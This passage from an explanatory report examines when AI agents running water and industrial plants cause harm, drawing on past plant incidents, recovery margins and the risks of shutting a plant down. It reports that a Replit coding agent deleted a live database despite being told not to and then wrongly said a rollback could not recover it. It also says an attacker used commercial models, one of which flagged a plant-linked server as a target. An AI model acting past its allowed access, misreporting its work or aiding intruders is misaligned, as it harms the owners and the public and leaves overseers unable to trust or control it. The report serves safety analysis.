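In their example the level rises quickly toward the alarm. The control system checks for alarms and responds at intervals, so the level has reached 96 by the time recovery begins. The operator then takes the correct action, closing the inlet valve and opening the drain. The valve takes about 3 seconds to close, and the level keeps rising by about 1.5 units a second in the meantime:

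96 + (3 × 1.5) = 100.5

The tank overflows even though the alarm and the response were both correct. At a level of 96, the rising water would fill the remaining 4 units in about 2.7 seconds, but the valve needed 3 seconds. For this valve and this rate of rise, recovery has to begin by the time the level reaches 95.5.

Small changes determine the outcome. If the level rises at a steady 1.5 units a second from the alarm onward, as assumed in the table, then recovery starts 4 seconds after the alarm.

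| Change to the example | Level when recovery begins | Level when the valve has closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 100.5 |
| Alarm at 88 instead of 90 | 94 | 98.5 |
| Recovery begins 1 second sooner | 94.5 | 99 |
| Valve closes in 2 seconds | 96 | 99 |
| Level rises at 2 units a second | 98 | 104 |

In Abbas and colleagues' records of normal operation, the same alarm and response worked, and the level peaked about 5 units below the limit. The alarm level was adequate for the usual rate of rise but not for a faster one, so a drill on an ordinary day would have given operators false confidence.

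Abbas and colleagues tested 517 attack scenarios on three testbeds: a miniature factory, a chemical process and a water treatment plant. The last two combine simulated processes with real PLCs. In 392 scenarios, or 76 percent, the system was past recovery when the alarm came. This happened in 123 of the 158 scenarios tested on the water treatment plant. The median remaining margin in those cases was 7 seconds, which gives an operator little time to read an alarm and act. An agent that took 5 seconds to respond would use most of it.

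In 222 of the 392 scenarios, recovery could not succeed in time. In the other 170, the recovery action caused a second problem. In the paper's example from the chemical process, operators cool an overheating reactor and vent its gas to a scrubber, which neutralizes it. If the process is already under enough stress, the extra gas can overwhelm the scrubber, and toxic gas may escape.

The researchers replayed the 392 scenarios with two published attack detectors, one that checks relationships the process should always obey and one based on the plant's physics. The detectors acted before the plant passed the point of recovery in only 28 and 20 percent of the scenarios, respectively. In the rest, the plant could not recover even though the researchers cut off the attacker's access at the moment of detection. Switching off a faulty agent at the same moment would leave the plant in the same position.

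The researchers deliberately searched for scenarios that would use up the recovery margin, so these percentages are not accident rates. Two other methods of generating attacks, which did not look for this problem, used up the margin in only 7 and 8 percent of their scenarios. Those scenarios were still attacks, so they don't show how often an agent's unintentional mistakes would use it up. The study does show that a plant can run out of recovery margin while still within its normal operating limits.

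The testbeds also had no separate safety instrumented system (SIS), and an automated program carried out the recovery steps, so the study does not show what an SIS or an experienced operator might have saved. The number of scenarios that could not be recovered fell from 392 to 111 with earlier alarms, limits on how fast equipment could change, and additional recovery steps. However, aggressive alarm settings can produce more false alarms, according to the study.

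An SIS can prevent physical damage but still interrupt the plant's service. Abbas and colleagues also simulated the steam boiler of a commercial fertilizer plant, using its control program and 12 days of records. In one scenario, the boiler's water level kept falling despite the normal recovery steps, so the protection system shut the boiler down, interrupting production. Abbas and colleagues count this as a failed recovery because those steps did not stabilize the level before it reached the shutdown threshold. The plant's engineers confirmed the problem and revised their guidance to call for earlier intervention and checks that valves respond.

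### Where the distinction weakens

Some data failures last longer than any process failure described so far. A tank that is slightly too full may be back to normal within the hour, but nobody can recall a leaked document. ASD's ACSC warns that engineering data can stay useful to an attacker for 20 years or more. Its example is knowing that a particular address in a control system operates a circuit breaker. A utility can change a stolen password in minutes, but it would have to reconfigure part of the plant to make that knowledge worthless.

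Many process errors do no harm, as when a PLC accepts a command that changes nothing in the plant. Even when Abbas and colleagues searched for unrecoverable states, the plant could recover in 125 of the 517 scenarios. Treating every wrong command as an emergency would therefore be a mistake, especially if the usual reaction were to stop the plant.

A data failure also becomes a process failure when the false data feeds a control loop. If a chlorine reading in last year's archive is wrong, someone can correct it without hurry. If the same reading goes to the PLC today, it changes the dose. Correcting the reading then fixes the next command, but the plant has already treated water with the wrong dose.

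Agents make this more common because they can act on information that a conventional controller never reads. If a clerk records a delivery of chlorine solution as stronger than it is, a PLC with no access to the delivery log keeps dosing as before, but an agent that calculates pump speed from the log will underdose the water. The log is then part of the control system, and an error in it deserves the same attention as a faulty sensor.

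The seriousness of an error depends less on whether it occurs in data or in equipment than on whether it can alter the process, how quickly the process would then move toward a limit, and how long a correction would take to work.

### What tests for leaks and harmful text miss

*AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with files and code, covers data leakage and the destruction of files or data but excludes physical action. That scope is reasonable for an office agent, but a good score is weak evidence of how the agent would run a plant. The benchmark's records include file differences, command logs, and exit codes, which show whether a program finished normally. These could show that an agent wrote 200 to a register, but not that the plant would now dose ten times too much chlorine.

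Tests for harmful text have a similar gap, because an instruction to set a register to 200 contains no threat, private information or dangerous recipe. Whether it is safe depends on the register's units, the pump's mode and the condition of the water. CISA and ASD's ACSC leave harmful content out of their plant guidance and note that current international standards for AI mostly concern its use in IT systems.

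Tests for data leaks and offensive text also miss failures to act. An agent that never acts can pass both while a tank it should be filling runs empty. A test can also miss a failure by ending too early. In Abbas and colleagues' example, the tank is still at 96 or below when the agent gives its last command and when the alarm sounds, so a test that ends at either point would not show an overflow. The simulation has to keep running long enough after the agent stops to show whether the valve closes in time.

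## What has happened in real plants so far?

Accidents at water plants have poisoned and infected people with no AI involved. Those at Camelford in England, Walkerton in Canada and Spencer in Massachusetts show how a wrong process state develops and how long it can go unnoticed.

### Camelford, 1988: a delivery to the wrong tank

On July 6, 1988, a relief tanker driver delivered 20 tonnes of aluminum sulfate solution, a coagulant, to the unstaffed Lowermoor treatment works near Camelford in Cornwall. According to the Committee on Toxicity's *Subgroup Report on the Lowermoor Water Pollution Incident* (2013), an official review of the health effects, the driver emptied the load into the chlorine disinfection tank instead of the coagulant storage tank. The disinfection tank was downstream of the filters, which normally help remove the aluminum, and just upstream of the reservoir that supplied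 the pipes.

The load contained 850 kg of aluminum. If it had mixed completely with the roughly 1,380 cubic meters of water in the reservoir, the concentration would have been about 616 mg per liter, or about 3,000 times the WHO guideline value of 0.2 mg per liter. The water company's laboratory work suggested a possible peak of 1,200 mg per liter, so the actual concentration remains uncertain.

Customers started complaining at about 8 p.m., three hours after the driver began unloading. The water tasted bad and felt sticky. Staff blamed its acidity on the equipment that adds lime to reduce acidity. At about 11 p.m. they began flushing the pipes into nearby rivers, which killed fish and drew much of the chemical still at the works into the distribution system. Staff discovered the real cause on the morning of July 8, about a day and a half after the delivery, when someone noticed the coagulant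 storage tank was low.

Flushing would have made sense if a lime pump had failed and the works was already producing good water again, but here it spread the contamination. An AI agent that attributed the acidity to the most familiar fault could make the same mistake. A simple check was the level of the storage tank, which a delivery of 15 cubic meters should have raised that evening.

The area had a summer population of about 20,000, though not everyone drank contaminated water. The acidic water also dissolved copper and lead from household plumbing. The committee concluded that the copper probably contributed to stomach and bowel symptoms in the first week or so, but the aluminum was unlikely to have caused lasting harm. It said the data were often sparse and recommended further study of people who had been infants or unborn at the time. BBC News' *Camelford water poisoning* reports that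 a coroner had said a year earlier that the incident may have contributed to one local woman's death.

### Walkerton, 2000: a dose that nobody checked

The outbreak in Walkerton, a town of 4,800 residents, killed seven people and made more than 2,300 ill. O'Connor (2002), in *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry*, traces the contamination mainly to manure on a farm near one of the town's wells, and finds that the farmer had followed proper practices. Two dangerous bacteria, *E. coli* O157:H7 and *Campylobacter jejuni*, entered the water system on or shortly after May 12, 2000, after five days of heavy rain. The utility was adding chlorine at the well, but the contamination very likely overwhelmed the chlorine.

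The unsafe control action at Walkerton was a failure to act. Staff checked the well on May 13, 14 and 15 without measuring the chlorine residual. According to O'Connor, a measurement on May 13 would almost certainly have shown no residual, and continuous monitors for chlorine and turbidity would have prevented the outbreak. The operators lacked the training to recognize that the well needed these monitors, and the provincial environment ministry's approvals and inspections had not led anyone to install them.

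For more than 20 years, staff had skipped measuring the chlorine residual on most days and written invented values in the daily records. An AI agent that relied on those records would have seen a plausible value on a day when the real one was probably zero. Better reasoning could not have replaced the missing measurement, although an agent might have become suspicious if the recorded values never changed with the weather.

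The warning to residents came late too. On May 17 a laboratory told the utility's manager that water samples contained *E. coli*. Two days later the manager told the local health unit that the water was "okay", and disclosed neither the test results nor the fact that another well had been running without a chlorinator. That well was not the source of the contamination. The health unit issued a boil-water advisory on May 21, about nine days after the bacteria entered the system. O'Connor estimates that if the manager had disclosed either fact on May 19, 300 to 400 people would not have become ill.

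### Spencer, 2007, and Oxford, 2021: too much alkali

Residents of Spencer began calling the police at about 6:30 a.m. on April 25, 2007, complaining of burning skin and rashes after they showered, according to WBUR's *Spencer Water Contaminated* (2007). The plant had added too much sodium hydroxide (lye). UPI (2007) reported that at least 93 people were hospitalized. WBUR's *Spencer Water OK to Drink* (2007) reported that nearly 100 people were treated for minor burns and rashes and that officials lifted their warning on April 27.

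Officials first blamed a malfunction. According to *Silent Attack* (Jones, 2007), investigators found a week later that two workers had forgotten to switch the lye feed from manual to automatic. An agent that overlooks a pump's mode could cause the same kind of overdose even when the equipment works properly. These accounts do not establish when the overdose began, so the delay before the first calls is unknown.

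Equipment failure caused a similar overdose in Oxford, Massachusetts, in 2021. WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation* (2022) reports that about eight gallons of undiluted potassium hydroxide flowed into a pipe after a valve malfunctioned, raising the pH to as high as 11 at one location. The pH probe did not detect the overdose, so no alarm sounded and the plant did not shut down. A customer reported the problem. WaterISAC's pH interlock would also fail to stop an overdose that its probe did not detect.

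Customers also raised the alarm at Camelford, where they could taste the aluminum sulfate, and at Spencer, where they could feel the lye. People cannot taste *E. coli*, so Walkerton's residents had no such warning. A utility that waits for complaints will therefore miss some of the most dangerous failures.

### Oldsmar, 2021: who changed the setting?

On February 5, 2021, the lye setting at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Scientific American's *How Hackers Tried to Add Dangerous Lye into a City's Water Supply* reported that an intruder had made the change through software that let staff control the plant's computers remotely. An operator immediately restored the normal setting, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2021). The county sheriff said the public was never at risk because the plant had other safeguards and would have checked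 the water before releasing it.

That account was later disputed. In 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, said that an employee had probably changed the setting by mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. The cause remains unclear.

The operator could correct the setting without knowing who had changed it. Preventing a repeat is harder because the fix depends on the cause. Closing off remote access would stop an intruder but not an employee at the plant's own keyboard. An AI agent would add another possible cause. If it used the staff's account, the plant's logs might not show whether an employee, an intruder or the agent had sent the command, so an agent needs its own account.

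### Attacks on water plants in 2026

In July 2026, attackers hit water utilities in at least seven US states, according to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The alert, which does not mention AI, reports that the attacks left some operators unable to monitor or control equipment and caused flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, so an interruption in pumping can also harm water quality.

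The harm an attack did depended partly on the plant's reserves and on whether staff could run it by hand. In Braham, Minnesota, the treatment plant stopped but residents did not lose water, because the town's tower usually holds enough for two days. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* gives the restart time as 90 minutes, compared with two hours in Roxey's account. Plymouth, another Minnesota city, found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations and ran them manually until it resolved the breach.

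The number of attacks overstates the number of outages. Attackers targeted at least 30 Minnesota water facilities, but Fortune (2026) reports that the state counted a community as affected whenever investigators confirmed malicious activity, even if its water kept flowing. Some places outside Minnesota issued boil-water notices. Officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, an article from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. By August 19, federal officials had not formally attributed the attacks to anyone (Khaleej Times, *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*, 2026).

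An attacker used AI against the water and drainage utility that serves metropolitan Monterrey in Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company that helped investigate, describes the intrusion as part of a campaign against Mexican government organizations between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI for much of the technical work and compromised the utility's office network. The attacker then tried to get from there into the control systems but failed, and Dragos found no evidence that those systems were breached.

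The attacker had not originally set out to reach industrial equipment. Anthropic's model, Claude, identified a server on the office network that connected to the plant and flagged it as a valuable target. Dragos concludes that current models help intruders find industrial equipment faster but do not give them new ways to manipulate it. This assessment could soon be outdated as models improve.

In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued a broader warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It reports that attackers were using AI-generated code against industrial controllers in water, energy, chemical and other plants. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably gathering information and preparing to disrupt plants later. They list safety incidents, equipment damage and interrupted services as possible results, but do not report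 that any had happened. The targeted controllers include models designed for safety functions, so a plant's protective systems may also be at risk.

In these cases, AI helped an unauthorized outsider. An agent that a utility has authorized to run equipment already has the access that the Monterrey attacker failed to get, so it can cause an accident without defeating any security.

### Where owners have let AI control equipment

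Google's data centers are an early example of an owner giving a learned system more authority in stages. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind announced that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. At that stage the system made recommendations, and staff decided whether to apply them.

In 2018 Google announced that the system was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors and chose settings, within safety limits, that it predicted would save energy. The local control system checked those settings before applying them, and operators could return to conventional automatic control at any time. This arrangement matches the constrained autonomous authority that Misra and colleagues describe.

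A chemical plant in Japan has also used a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In early 2022, the automation company Yokogawa and the plant's owner, JSR, let it operate part of a distillation column for 35 days. Conventional control had not handled that part of the process well, so staff had been adjusting its valves by hand. The business, by then called ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023.

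*GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) used data from a working drinking water treatment plant to train a system that predicts future sensor readings. The paper presents prediction as a step toward automating treatment, but the system did not control the plant.

Announcements of "AI-run" plants often leave unclear whether the software changes settings itself or only recommends changes. Readers need to know which settings it can change, whether a person approves each change, and whether it has run on a live process or only in a simulator. A year of good results from a system that recommends chlorine doses does not show what would happen if it set the dose itself, because operators may have ignored its worst advice.

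The cooling system and the distillation controller are learned controllers with fixed inputs and outputs. Their record supports giving AI direct control of a well-defined task, but it is weaker evidence for giving control to a language-model agent that chooses its own tools.

### Has an authorized agent caused an accident?

None of the accidents or attacks described here is a confirmed case of an authorized AI agent changing a live industrial process by mistake. This is only weak evidence that such agents are safe, because very few plants may have let one send commands. To estimate how often these mistakes happen, researchers would need to know how many agents have been allowed to send commands, and for how long.

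An agent's role in an accident could also go unrecognized. Officials in Spencer initially described a mistake by two workers as a malfunction, and the cause at Oldsmar was still in dispute two years later. In NIST's conveyor exercise, management disciplined an operator for a change that an intruder had made. An agent's mistake could likewise be recorded as a faulty sensor or an operator's error, especially if nobody had saved the data and instructions the agent was using.

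Even a utility that identifies the mistake may have little reason to publish it. If an interlock stops the pump or an operator corrects the setpoint in time, customers notice nothing. Walkerton's manager concealed far more serious information while people were falling ill. Reporting systems for cyberattacks may also miss an agent's mistakes. In their alert, the FBI and EPA ask utilities for details such as unusual network addresses, but an authorized agent would send a bad command from its usual address.

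Outside industrial plants, an authorized agent has caused damage by mistake. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an AI coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database, even though he had told it not to change anything without permission. The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

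The database deletion shows that an instruction may not restrain an agent that has the access to act. If a utility told an agent to leave the dosing pump alone but let its account write to the pump, the agent could still change the dose. In a plant, an interlock might block a dangerous command to a pump, and one deleted database is not enough to estimate how often an agent would send one.

A waterworks that disconnects an AI agent during a storm still has to treat the water, so an operator or another control system has to take over at once. A software company, by comparison, can usually switch off a coding agent without interrupting a service the public depends on.

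## When is stopping more dangerous than carrying on?

"Stopping" an AI agent can mean anything from ignoring one of its commands to shutting down the whole waterworks. The fallback, which is whatever runs the process after the stop, differs in each case.

### Five kinds of stop

| Stop | What runs the process afterward | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one command | The agent and the ordinary control loops, at the old settings | The plant may have needed the command |
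| Disconnect the agent | The PLCs, at the last setpoints the agent wrote, with operators watching | Those setpoints may be the problem |
| Hold the last setting | Nothing adjusts the pump or valve, which stays where it was | The setting becomes wrong when the flow or the water changes |
| Trip one unit | The remaining units, or a standby if the plant has one | The remaining units have to carry more load |
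| Stop the plant | Stored water, until it runs out | Customers lose pressure, then water |

Refusing a command is the mildest of these, but it does harm if the agent was right, for example in asking for more coagulant after a storm. The agent also has to find out about the refusal, or it may carry on as if the dose had risen.

Disconnecting the agent leaves the PLCs holding whatever setpoints it wrote last, so operators need a list of safe setpoints to restore. An agent that loses its connection halfway through washing a filter may leave valves open that the next step would have closed, and somebody has to finish the sequence by hand.

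If the plant holds the last setting when an agent stops, the effect depends on which setting it holds. If it holds the chlorine setpoint, the PLC still adjusts the dosing pump as conditions change. If it holds the pump's speed, the pump keeps adding chlorine at the same rate when the flow falls overnight, so the dose rises, as it would with a pump left in manual.

A trip is an automatic protective shutdown. Tripping one unit, such as a chlorine dosing pump, often ends the danger while the rest of the plant keeps running. But a plant cannot run for long without chlorine, so even a small trip can force a larger one.

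Stopping a whole plant safely takes working equipment. On January 6, 2025, a winter storm cut power to the water treatment plant in Richmond, Virginia, for about 80 minutes, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025). The pumps stopped, but water kept flowing by gravity through the filters into the clearwell, the tank that holds filtered water. The clearwell overflowed and flooded the underground rooms that held the pumps and electrical equipment. Controls with backup batteries should have closed the filter valves but failed, and the investigators attributed the crisis to the city's failure to test those controls. The power company had fully restored electricity by 9:39 that morning, according to Axios' *Timeline* (2025), but the plant did not return to normal production until January 9.

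No AI was involved in Richmond. An agent that stopped the pumps and left the filter valves open could cause the same flood.

### What lost pressure does

Water pipes leak, and the pressure inside normally pushes clean water out through the holes. If that pressure falls below the pressure of the groundwater outside, dirty water flows into the pipe.

Even a short outage can let contaminants into the pipes, because a pump that stops abruptly sends a wave of low pressure through them. *The Potential for Health Risks from Intrusion of Contaminants* (LeChevallier, Gullick and Karim, 2015) describes a routine test in which a utility shut down and restarted the main pumps at its treatment plant. Near the plant, the pressure fell from at least 125 pounds per square inch (psi) to 18 psi. Several miles away, it fell to −10 psi and stayed negative for 16 seconds. The pressure still went negative when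 the utility repeated the test with the pump valves closing over 30 seconds instead of 20. An agent that stops a pump by mistake may therefore let contaminants in even if it restarts the pump a minute later.

How much outside water gets into a pipe depends mostly on the size of the holes. In a model that LeChevallier and colleagues cite, a power loss makes the pressure negative for 30 seconds in a pipe ten feet below the water table. An eighth-inch hole lets in 1.2 gallons, and a one-inch hole lets in 58. That water may well be infectious. Researchers took 66 samples of soil and water from right beside drinking water pipes at eight US utilities, and 56 percent contained viruses. But monitoring of about ten systems rarely found negative pressures in routine operation. All the negative pressures recorded up to that point had followed power outages or other pump shutdowns.

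There is some evidence that water outages make people ill. *Water Distribution System Deficiencies and Gastrointestinal Illness* (Ercumen, Gruber and Colford, 2014) pooled earlier studies and found that people who had been through a temporary outage were about 3.3 times as likely to have a stomach or bowel illness, though the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 1.5 to 7.2. The figure may also be too high, because people know when their water has been off, and that could make them more likely to report an upset stomach. When the same review compared ordinary tap water with water that households had treated again, tap water looked worse only in studies where people knew which they were drinking.

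After a loss of pressure, utilities commonly tell customers to boil their water until tests show it is safe. Richmond issued its advisory at about 4:30 p.m. on the day of the power cut and lifted it five days later. Residents of neighboring Henrico and Hanover also began losing pressure on the afternoon of the power cut, according to Axios.

A boil-water notice is little use when the water supply fails. Fire crews need water from hydrants, and buildings need pressure for their sprinklers. Hospitals need water to sterilize instruments, run dialysis machines and flush toilets. A town can hand out bottled water for drinking, but not nearly enough for these other uses.

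Stopping a wastewater plant can be more dangerous than running it, because sewage keeps arriving. Suppose a pumping station's collecting tank has room for another 20 cubic meters and receives 60 an hour. If an agent stops the pumps, the tank fills in 20 minutes. After that, sewage backs up into basements or overflows into a street or river. Many plants also rely on bacteria that need a constant supply of air from blowers. If the blowers stay off too long, the bacteria die, and treatment can take days or weeks to recover after the air is restored.

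### How long can a plant stay off?

Stored water gives a drinking water plant more time before a stop cuts off supply. If a town uses 10,000 cubic meters a day and has 5,000 in storage, the water lasts 12 hours with the plant off. People may not notice a one-hour stop, but a 13-hour stop would leave them without water.

| Situation | How long 5,000 cubic meters lasts |
|---|---|
| Plant off, average demand | 12 hours |
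| Plant off, demand twice the average | 6 hours |
| Plant off, 1,000 cubic meters kept back for firefighting | 9.6 hours |
| Plant running at half the average demand | 24 hours |
| Plant running at 80 percent of the average demand | 60 hours |

People on high ground have less time than the table shows, because they lose pressure before the tanks are empty. It is worth keeping part of a plant running because the tanks then last longer, as the last two rows show. At 80 percent output, the town has two and a half days to find the fault or persuade people to use a fifth less water.

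Short stops can drain storage if they come too often. Suppose this plant can produce at most 12,000 cubic meters a day, which is 500 an hour, while the town uses about 417 an hour. A two-hour trip takes 833 cubic meters out of storage. Once the plant is running again, it has only 83 an hour to spare, so it needs ten hours to make up the loss. Storage can therefore recover fully from one such trip every 12 hours. If the plant trips every eight hours instead, it still runs three quarters of the time, but storage falls by 333 cubic meters each time, or 1,000 a day, and the town runs out of water in five days.

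Something like this happened at the Pembury treatment works in Kent, England, in November 2025. More and more solids were reaching the later stages of treatment, and the works shut itself down each time the water became too cloudy to disinfect reliably. The Drinking Water Inspectorate (2026) found that the safeguards had worked correctly and that no undisinfected water left the site during the shutdowns. But the shutdowns drained the storage reservoir, which had no other source, and Tunbridge Wells began to lose its supply on November 29. The loss of supply and the boil-water notice that followed affected up to 60,170 people, according to the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *South East Water, Tunbridge Wells investigation conclusion* (2026).

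Staff adjusted the chemical dose, washed the filters and ran water to waste, but none of this fixed the underlying fault, so the works could not keep running. The inspectorate called the event foreseeable and preventable. It blamed long-standing weaknesses in treatment, monitoring and maintenance rather than exceptional conditions in the untreated water. A companion letter (2026) also criticized the company's emergency preparedness.

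The decision to stop usually depends on a guess about how long the stop will last. South East Water at first expected to solve the problem quickly, according to its *Boil notice for customers in Tunbridge Wells*. An AI agent considering a shutdown would have to make the same guess, and would also need to know how much water was in storage. A shutdown that is harmless when the tanks are full may be the wrong choice six hours later, even if the sensor readings are the same.

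### False trips and missed dangers

Engineers have long faced this tradeoff with the sensors that shut down a plant. A sensor can miss a real danger, or it can cause a spurious trip, which is a shutdown when there is no real danger. Adding a second sensor reduces one kind of failure and may increase the other.

Consider a turbidity sensor that shuts a plant down when the water gets too cloudy. Four numbers describe it:

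- L is how often it fails in a way that would make it miss a danger, here 0.02 times a year. Nobody notices such a failure until the next test.
- T is the time between tests, here one year.
- S is how often it gives a false signal to shut down, here 0.05 times a year.
- R is the time it takes to repair a sensor that has given a false signal, here 24 hours, or 0.00274 years.

The chance that the sensor fails during the year is about LT, or 2 percent. On average, a failure happens halfway between tests and goes unnoticed until the next test, so the average chance that the sensor is not working when needed is LT/2, or 1 percent. Engineers call this the average probability of failure on demand.

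If either of two sensors can trip the plant, the protection fails only if both have failed. The average chance of that is (LT)²/3. But a false signal from either sensor also stops the plant, so the rate of spurious trips doubles to 2S.

With three sensors, the plant can require two to agree before it trips. Protection then fails if any two sensors have failed. Because there are three possible pairs, the chance of this is (LT)², three times as high as with the two-sensor arrangement. A spurious trip now requires two false signals close together. Any of the three sensors can give the first, at a rate of 3S, and the chance that one of the other two gives a second before the repair is finished is about 2SR. The rate of spurious trips is therefore about 6S²R.

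*Calculation of PFD using RBD* (Lundteigen and Rausand) gives the formulas for missed dangers, and *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives those for false trips.

| Arrangement | Average chance of failing on demand | Spurious trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | LT/2 = 0.01 | S = 0.05, or one in 20 years |
| Either of two | (LT)²/3 = 0.00013 | 2S = 0.10, or one in 10 years |
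| Two of three | (LT)² = 0.0004 | 6S²R = 0.00004, or one in about 24,000 years |

Two-out-of-three voting seems to be a very good tradeoff. It misses danger somewhat more often than one-out-of-two voting, but it almost never stops the plant unnecessarily.

The estimate of one false trip in 24,000 years is too optimistic because the formulas assume that the sensors fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several of them at once. Two turbidity sensors may draw their water through the same tube, which can clog, or a technician may calibrate both with the same bad solution. If 5 percent of dangerous sensor failures have a shared cause, those failures act like one extra sensor that the plant depends on. They add 0.05 × LT/2, or 0.0005, to the chance of failing on demand.

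That is nearly four times the earlier figure of 0.00013 for the two-sensor arrangement, so most of the remaining risk comes from shared causes. The second sensor is still well worth having, because the pair fails on about 0.06 percent of demands, compared with 1 percent for a single sensor. This is a 16-fold improvement, rather than the 75-fold improvement calculated with the simple formula. Adding a third or fourth sensor of the same type would do little to reduce the remaining risk, but a separate sampling tube or a different kind of instrument might help.

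Shared causes also produce false trips. If they account for 5 percent of false signals, the two-of-three arrangement trips falsely about once in 400 years instead of once in 24,000. That is still far less often than the once in ten years expected when either of two sensors can cause a trip, and the difference grows with the size of the plant. A plant with 20 protective functions can expect two false trips a year if each uses either of two sensors, but only one in about 20 years if each uses two of three.

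Ye points out that IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in process plants, requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips, but that safety engineers often overlook this requirement. This is partly because a related standard, IEC 61508, classifies a spurious trip as a "safe failure", since it leaves the equipment in a safe state. That label may be right for a pump on its own, but it does not fit one that supplies a hospital.

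Ye warns that false trips can also lead operators to distrust a safety function and bypass it, and that every restart is another opportunity for human error. Lundteigen and Rausand add in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that shutting down and starting up put extra stress on equipment. A command check that refuses too many of an agent's good commands has much the same drawbacks.

Better sensors would not have saved Pembury, though. Its trips were not spurious, because the water really was too cloudy.

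### An agent that decides when to reset

A learned agent can also decide when to interrupt a process. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026), of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, trained an agent to respond to intruders. Their study shows that its decisions depend heavily on how much its designers penalize interruptions.

The simulation is a small plant network with two water tanks, a PLC for each tank, and three supervisory computers (two operator screens and an engineering workstation). An attacker starts in the office network, breaks into one of the supervisory computers, learns how it controls the PLCs, and then tampers with a tank.

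Every 30 seconds, the defending agent gets six packet counts: one for traffic between the parts of the network, one for each of the three computers and one for each PLC. It does not see the tank levels. It can reset one computer, one tank's process or everything, or it can take no action. A reset reboots the machine and changes its address and login details, which shuts the attacker out but may briefly disrupt the plant.

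The researchers gave each outcome a cost per 30-second period, and the agent learned to keep the total low.

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| A tank process is corrupted | 10 per period |
| The attacker has scanned a computer | 0.2 per period |
| The attacker has broken into a computer | 1.5 per period |
| The attacker has learned to control the PLCs from it | 3.5 per period |
| Reset one computer | 2 |
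| Reset one tank process | 3 |
| Reset everything | 12 |

Le and Stadler recorded 14 days of traffic on the software network to learn what packet counts each kind of attack produces. They then used reinforcement learning to train the agent in a faster simulation. Each training run covered 50,000 simulated attacks, each lasting 100 periods. The most successful version kept a running estimate of the probability that each computer and tank was compromised, and based its decisions on that estimate instead of the raw packet counts.

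On the software network, this version faced three attackers: one that went straight for the tanks, one that explored first, and one that changed its route after a reset. Its costs came close to those of an agent that could see everything the attacker did, but it did somewhat worse than in the simulation it was trained in. A real plant would differ from the simulation in more ways, so the drop in performance could well be larger.

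**The 30 percent rule.** The researchers also compared the agent with a simple rule that looks only one period ahead. Let p be the agent's belief, from 0 to 1, that a tank process is corrupted. Leaving the tank alone for one period has an expected cost of 10p, and resetting it costs 3. So the rule resets when

10p > 3, or p > 0.3

A defender that follows this rule resets a tank when the estimated chance that it is corrupted is 35 percent, so about two in three of those resets are unnecessary. This is reasonable because a corrupted tank costs more than three times as much as a reset.

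The researchers chose these costs, however, and an owner might choose different ones. Suppose a reset interrupts the supply to a hospital, and the owner sets its cost at 8. The agent then resets only when 10p is greater than 8, so the threshold rises to 80 percent. With the same attacker, the same packet counts and the same belief of 50 percent, an agent using the researchers' costs resets the tank, while an agent using this owner's costs leaves it running.

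The threshold falls further when the calculation covers more periods, because a corrupted tank in this model stays corrupted until someone resets it. If the corruption would otherwise last n periods, leaving the tank alone costs 10pn, and the threshold is the cost of the reset divided by 10n.

| How long the corruption would last | Threshold if a reset costs 3 | Threshold if a reset costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
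| 1 period (30 seconds) | 30 percent | 80 percent |
| 2 periods | 15 percent | 40 percent |
| 4 periods | 7.5 percent | 20 percent |

This calculation assumes that the reset solves the problem. If the attacker still controls a computer that can command the PLC, they may corrupt the tank again a minute later, and the plant will have gone through a reset for very little benefit. Waiting another 30 seconds also has some value, because it gives the agent another set of packet counts, which may be enough to decide whether to reset when its belief is close to the threshold.

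Under the one-period rule, even a certain break-in would not be enough reason to reset a computer, because the penalty is 1.5 per period for a break-in and 2 for a reset. The rule would call for a reset only if there were more than a one-in-four chance that the attacker had also learned to control the PLCs from that computer. The learned agent can account for what the attacker is likely to do next, which may be why it consistently beat the rule in simulation.

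Le and Stadler say they have not yet considered operational safety and leave it to later work. They also assume that every action takes effect at once. These are large omissions for a waterworks. The cost of resetting a tank process is always 3, whether the tank is full at midnight or nearly empty during a fire. An owner could instead let the cost rise as storage falls, say from 1 with full tanks to 8 with nearly empty ones, which would raise the one-period threshold from 10 to 80 percent. But the agent would need the water level as an input, and this one receives only network traffic.

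### Shut down, or keep a poorer service running?

"If in doubt, shut down" is a good rule for many machines because it is simple, engineers can test it in advance, and nobody has to make a fine judgment in an emergency. But it can also stop a machine unnecessarily. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a mobile robot that is often out of action for no good reason because it stops whenever it detects something in its path. It would get more done if it steered around obstacles, but its designers would have to foresee every kind of obstacle. Adler and Klaes also warn that a shutdown in the wrong situation can itself be dangerous.

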